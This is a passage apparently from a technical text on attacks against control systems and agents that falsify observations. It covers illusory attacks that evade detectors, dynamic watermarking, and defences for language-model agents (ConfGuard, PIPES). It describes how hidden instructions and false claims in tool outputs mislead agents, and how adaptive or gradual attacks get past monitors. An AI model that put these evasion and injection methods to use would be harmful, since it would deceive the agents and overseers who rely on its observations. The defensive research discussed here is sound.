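A detector works by finding differences between the observations under attack and normal ones. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, designed attacks that keep these differences small. Let ρ be the probability distribution of the sequences of observations and actions in normal operation, and ρ_ν the distribution when attacker ν is present. The attacker minimises the policy's return while keeping

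KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ κ

The KL divergence is the average of log(ρ/ρ_ν) over normal sequences, and it is zero only if every sequence is equally likely with and without the attack. Unlike a falsification budget, κ limits how much the statistics change, so a single false observation can be far from the truth and still satisfy the constraint.

The paper illustrates this with a one-step task. The system starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and the policy chooses between two actions. With true observations, its expected return is 1. An unrestricted attacker reduces this to 0 by always reporting the wrong state. However, the policy then observes A in two-thirds of episodes instead of one-third, a change that would be detectable within a few dozen episodes.

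A perfect illusory attack, with κ = 0, avoids this. The attacker always reports B when the true state is A, and reports A half the time when it is B. The policy observes A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and B with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, exactly as in normal operation, so the attack leaves no statistical trace. It deceives the policy in two-thirds of episodes and reduces its return to 1/6, which is slightly less damage than the attacker could do without the constraint.

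No detector that receives only the agent's observations and actions can recognise a perfect illusory attack. Every sequence of observations and actions is equally likely with and without the attack, so a detector that gives false alarms in 3% of normal episodes also flags 3% of attacked episodes.

For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues used a simulator to build perfect attacks. The first false observation is the mirror image of the true starting state, which is equally likely to occur at the start. The attacker then simulates the rest of the episode from that false state. In Cart Pole, the policy balances the simulated pole while the real one falls. The researchers also trained attackers with a small positive κ, which they adjusted to the detector's sensitivity.

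The detector was a learned model of how each system moves, with a threshold that gave false alarms in about 3% of normal episodes. Each cell in the last three columns of the table shows the return and the share of episodes the detector flagged. SA-RL and the illusory attack had the same falsification budget, and the perfect attack had a larger one.

| Task | Return without attack | SA-RL | Illusory | Perfect illusory |
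|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 / 100% | −980 / 3.6% | −1,205 / 3.0% |
| Cart Pole | 500 | 9 / 100% | 11 / 3.7% | 30 / 3.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 / 100% | −241 / 0% | 6 / 2.9% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 / 95.6% | −261 / 1.6% | 679 / 3.1% |

The perfect attacks were dangerous in three of the tasks but reduced the return by less than a third in Hopper. In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 3.1% of normal episodes but never flagged the ordinary illusory attack, evidently because the false observations fitted its model better than real ones do. A detector that also flagged suspiciously regular episodes might have caught this attack, so only the perfect version is undetectable in principle.

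People did no better than the detector. Ten graduate students watched videos of Cart Pole and Pendulum and marked those in which the system seemed different from the one in an introductory video. They marked 34% of the normal videos, 32% of those under the illusory attack and 81% of those under SA-RL. The test is weak because it had only ten participants and they marked a third of the normal videos, but the gap between the two attacks is large.

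Perfect imitation requires the attacker to know how the system moves, control every observation from the start, and know every action the system takes. A sensor the attacker can't reach would expose the imaginary episode, and so would actions the attacker can't predict.

### Secret variation in the actions

In dynamic watermarking, the actuator adds a small random variation to every command and keeps the values secret. True measurements contain the effects of this variation, but an attacker who invents measurements can't reproduce those effects. *An Online Detection Framework for Cyber Attacks on Automatic Generation Control* (2017) explains for power grids that the attacker may know the variation's probability distribution, because only the actual values have to stay secret.

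In the simplest case, the quantity y that the sensor measures changes according to

y[t+1] = a·y[t] + b·(u[t] + e[t]) + w[t]

Here u is the policy's command, e is the secret variation, and w is ordinary disturbance with variance σ_w². The sensor reports z, which should equal y. The actuator subtracts everything it can predict from the report. As *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) sets out, a true sensor then satisfies, over a long period,

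average of (z[t+1] − a·z[t] − b·u[t] − b·e[t])² = σ_w²

If the actuator leaves out the term b·e[t], the average for a true sensor should rise to σ_w² + b²σ_e², where σ_e² is the variance of the secret variation.

Suppose the braking vehicle secretly varies its speed so that the distance it covers between readings has a standard deviation of 0.05 m, while bumps and wind add variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. For a true sensor, the averages in the two tests are 0.0100 and 0.0125 m². An attacker invents a steadily falling distance and adds random noise of variance s² to make it look natural. The averages are then s² + 0.0025 and s². Matching the true sensor would require s² to be 0.0075 m² for the first test and 0.0125 m² for the second, so the attacker always fails at least one.

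The test is too slow to protect this vehicle, though. The secret variation correlates at about 0.45 with the changes a true sensor reports, and not at all with invented ones. An estimate of this correlation from n readings has a typical error of about 1/√n, so it takes about 80 readings, or eight seconds, to tell true readings from invented ones with a 2% chance of mistaking either for the other. The attack takes seven readings, or 31 if the vehicle checks them against its wheels.

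Watermarking also does not reliably expose an attacker who adds 7 m to each true reading, because those readings still contain the secret variation and only the initial jump is suspicious. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) proves that the distortion an attacker can add without detection is "essentially zero in a mean-square sense", but this is a long-run average, so a single jump has a negligible effect on it. The method is better suited to industrial plants, where an attacker might replay old measurements for hours.

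Watermarking also requires a good model of how the system responds. *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to all linear systems whose behaviour doesn't change over time. In its simulations of autonomous vehicles, the paper's tests could distinguish attacks from wind, which poorly designed tests could not do. The manufacturing survey reports that researchers have also tried watermarking on a laboratory process control system and on a real autonomous vehicle.

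Watermarking detects an attack but doesn't recover the true measurement. The survey suggests switching to manual control, replacing the sensor or rebooting the system. *Sensor Switching Control Under Attacks Detectable by Finite Sample Dynamic Watermarking Tests* (2019) combines watermarking tests with switching to another sensor.

### Checks for language-model agents

Language-model agents also act on observations that someone else may control. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) studies an agent that decides when engines need maintenance. The agent acts on estimates from a separate network, which uses sensor data to predict how many more cycles an engine will last.

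ConfGuard's sensor check resembles the comparison with wheel measurements. An engine's remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. The monitor takes the last 30 estimates it accepted for an engine, subtracts the cycles that have passed since each one, and compares the new estimate with the median of the results. Estimates are capped at 125 cycles, so the monitor allows a healthy engine to stay at that value. If the new estimate is too far from the median, a person makes the decision.

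Arunkumar and colleagues tested this on data from 100 simulated aircraft engines. The table shows how often false sensor data could make a healthy engine appear to need urgent maintenance.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | not applicable |
| Adversarial training | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Statistical outlier detector | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| ConfGuard's sensor check | 0.6% | 4.6% |

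The outlier detector stopped the fixed attack completely but failed half the time against an attacker who knew its threshold. Its score has no physical meaning, so the detector, unlike ConfGuard's check, sets no limit on how far an undetected attack can move the estimate.

The 4.6% applies to an attacker who makes one attempt against a history of true estimates. A patient attacker can change the estimate gradually, because each false estimate that the monitor accepts becomes part of the history for later comparisons. This attacker succeeded 63.8% of the time. Updating the reference only at inspections, every 25 cycles, reduced this to 48.0%, but an interval of 50 cycles gave 65.5% because the reference was too old to be useful. The braking vehicle has the same problem when it compares only successive readings, and the remedy is again to compare against a trusted earlier reading.

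ConfGuard also protects against instructions that an attacker hides in maintenance manuals. It uses a fixed rule to work out the urgency of maintenance from the estimate, and rejects the agent's decision if its urgency differs. This blocked every hidden instruction that tried to change the urgency. But when Arunkumar and colleagues used this rule without the sensor check, attacks through the sensors succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% for the agent alone. The agent alone had sometimes cautiously asked for an inspection, whereas the rule forced it to follow the false estimate. With both checks, attacks through the sensors succeeded 12% of the time.

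Hidden text can also mislead an agent without containing any instruction. Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh (2026), in *PIPES*, describe an agent that must order from the highest-rated restaurant. A merchant rated 3.9 writes in its product tags that its platform rating is 4.9, and the agent orders there instead of choosing a restaurant with a genuine rating of 4.5. A guard that reviews only the order finds nothing wrong, because the order is consistent with the ratings in the agent's data.

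PIPES screens tool outputs before they reach the agent. It records who controls each part of an output and what that part should contain. For example, a merchant's tags may describe a dish but not set a platform rating. For emails and web pages, the expected content depends on why the agent opened them. A language model looks for text that goes beyond the expected content or contradicts a more trusted source, and PIPES removes that text.

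Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES against an adaptive attacker who had ten attempts and could read the reasoning of both the agent and the defence after each failure. Across six sets of tasks, PIPES reduced the attacker's average success rate from 84.7% to 2.3% for an agent based on Gemma 4 31B, and from 21.6% to 1.1% for one based on GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents completed slightly more of their ordinary tasks with PIPES than without. Three of the six sets contained only 20 attacks each, so the small differences between sets mean little.

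PIPES checks whether a source has the authority to make a claim, not whether the claim is true. If an attacker compromises a thermometer and reports a false but plausible temperature, the value passes the check. Similarly, a spoofed LiDAR can attach a valid code to a false distance.

### When the fallback is the target

An attacker may want a sensor check to fail, because the system then has to do something else. Arunkumar and colleagues tested an attacker who tried only to trigger ConfGuard's sensor check, and 96.1% of decisions went to a person. The agent made no harmful decisions, but it also did almost no useful work. They estimated the cost in staff time at $43 per decision, compared with $6.90 in normal operation. Such an attack is easy to notice because referrals rise far above their usual level. The researchers suggest an alarm based on this rise but haven't tested one.

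If the braking vehicle stops whenever a reading fails the wheel check, a single bad reading can stop it on a motorway or a level crossing. This is easier for an attacker than causing a collision, which takes at least six false readings even without the check. Jamming would also stop a vehicle that halts whenever it can't authenticate its satellite position. Switching to a more cautious policy has a milder version of this problem, because an attacker who can trigger the switch can slow the vehicle at will.

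A better fallback lets the system keep operating by relying on information the attacker hasn't touched. If the last trusted reading was 40 m, the vehicle can ignore the failed readings, use its wheel rotation to measure 25 m of travel, and then brake as it would have done without the attack. It can't detect new obstacles in the meantime, so it should also slow down. If the readings don't recover within a set distance, it can pull over at a safe place instead of stopping where the attacker chose.

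### Choosing a defence

The best defence depends first on which channel the attacker can reach.

| What the attacker can do | Defence to consider first | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Alter data on a link | Codes with a counter or time stamp | False signals at the sensor |
| Send false signals to a sensor | Signal authentication, other types of sensor, physical checks | Jamming, slow drift, attacks on several sensors |
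| Make small changes to images or many readings | Hardened policy, detection and denoising | Adaptive attacks, imitation of normal sequences |
| Invent or replay measurements for a long time | Secret variation in the actions | Short attacks, fixed offsets |
| Write text that an agent reads | Checks on source and expected content | False statements from the proper source |

Physical checks usually add the least overhead. Those in ConfGuard take about a tenth of a millisecond per decision, while its language model takes about 23 seconds. An extra sensor adds hardware to every vehicle, and PIPES adds a call to a language model for each tool output it screens. Detection and denoising requires two more networks but leaves the policy unchanged, which matters if the owner isn't allowed to retrain it.

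Even a low false-alarm rate can produce frequent alarms in any monitor that runs continuously, including one trained on crashes from fuzzing. A vehicle that takes ten readings a second checks 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 readings would trigger the fallback 3.6 times an hour. Greater sensitivity may also add little protection. In a version of ConfGuard with a shorter history, raising the target for false alarms from 5% to 20% of normal decisions increased their cost from $1.33 to $7.44 per decision, but reduced the patient attacker's success only from 86.8% to 77.5%.

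Real attacks are also rare, so most alarms may be false even with a good detector. Suppose one drive in 10,000 is under attack, and the detector catches 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on 3% of normal drives. Only about one alarm in 300 is then real. Whether to act on such an alarm depends on what each mistake costs. Arunkumar and colleagues assume $45 for referring a decision to a person and $50,000 for a missed engine failure. At those prices, a referral is worthwhile if it has at least a 1 in 1,100 chance of preventing a failure, so referring every alarm is justified even though only about one in 300 is real.

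An emergency stop on a motorway, however, can itself cause a crash. When one alarm in 300 is real, stopping every time makes sense only if a missed attack does about 300 times as much harm as a needless stop. Otherwise, the vehicle should slow down and rely on its wheel measurements after a first alarm, and make an emergency stop only if an independent sensor also detects danger.
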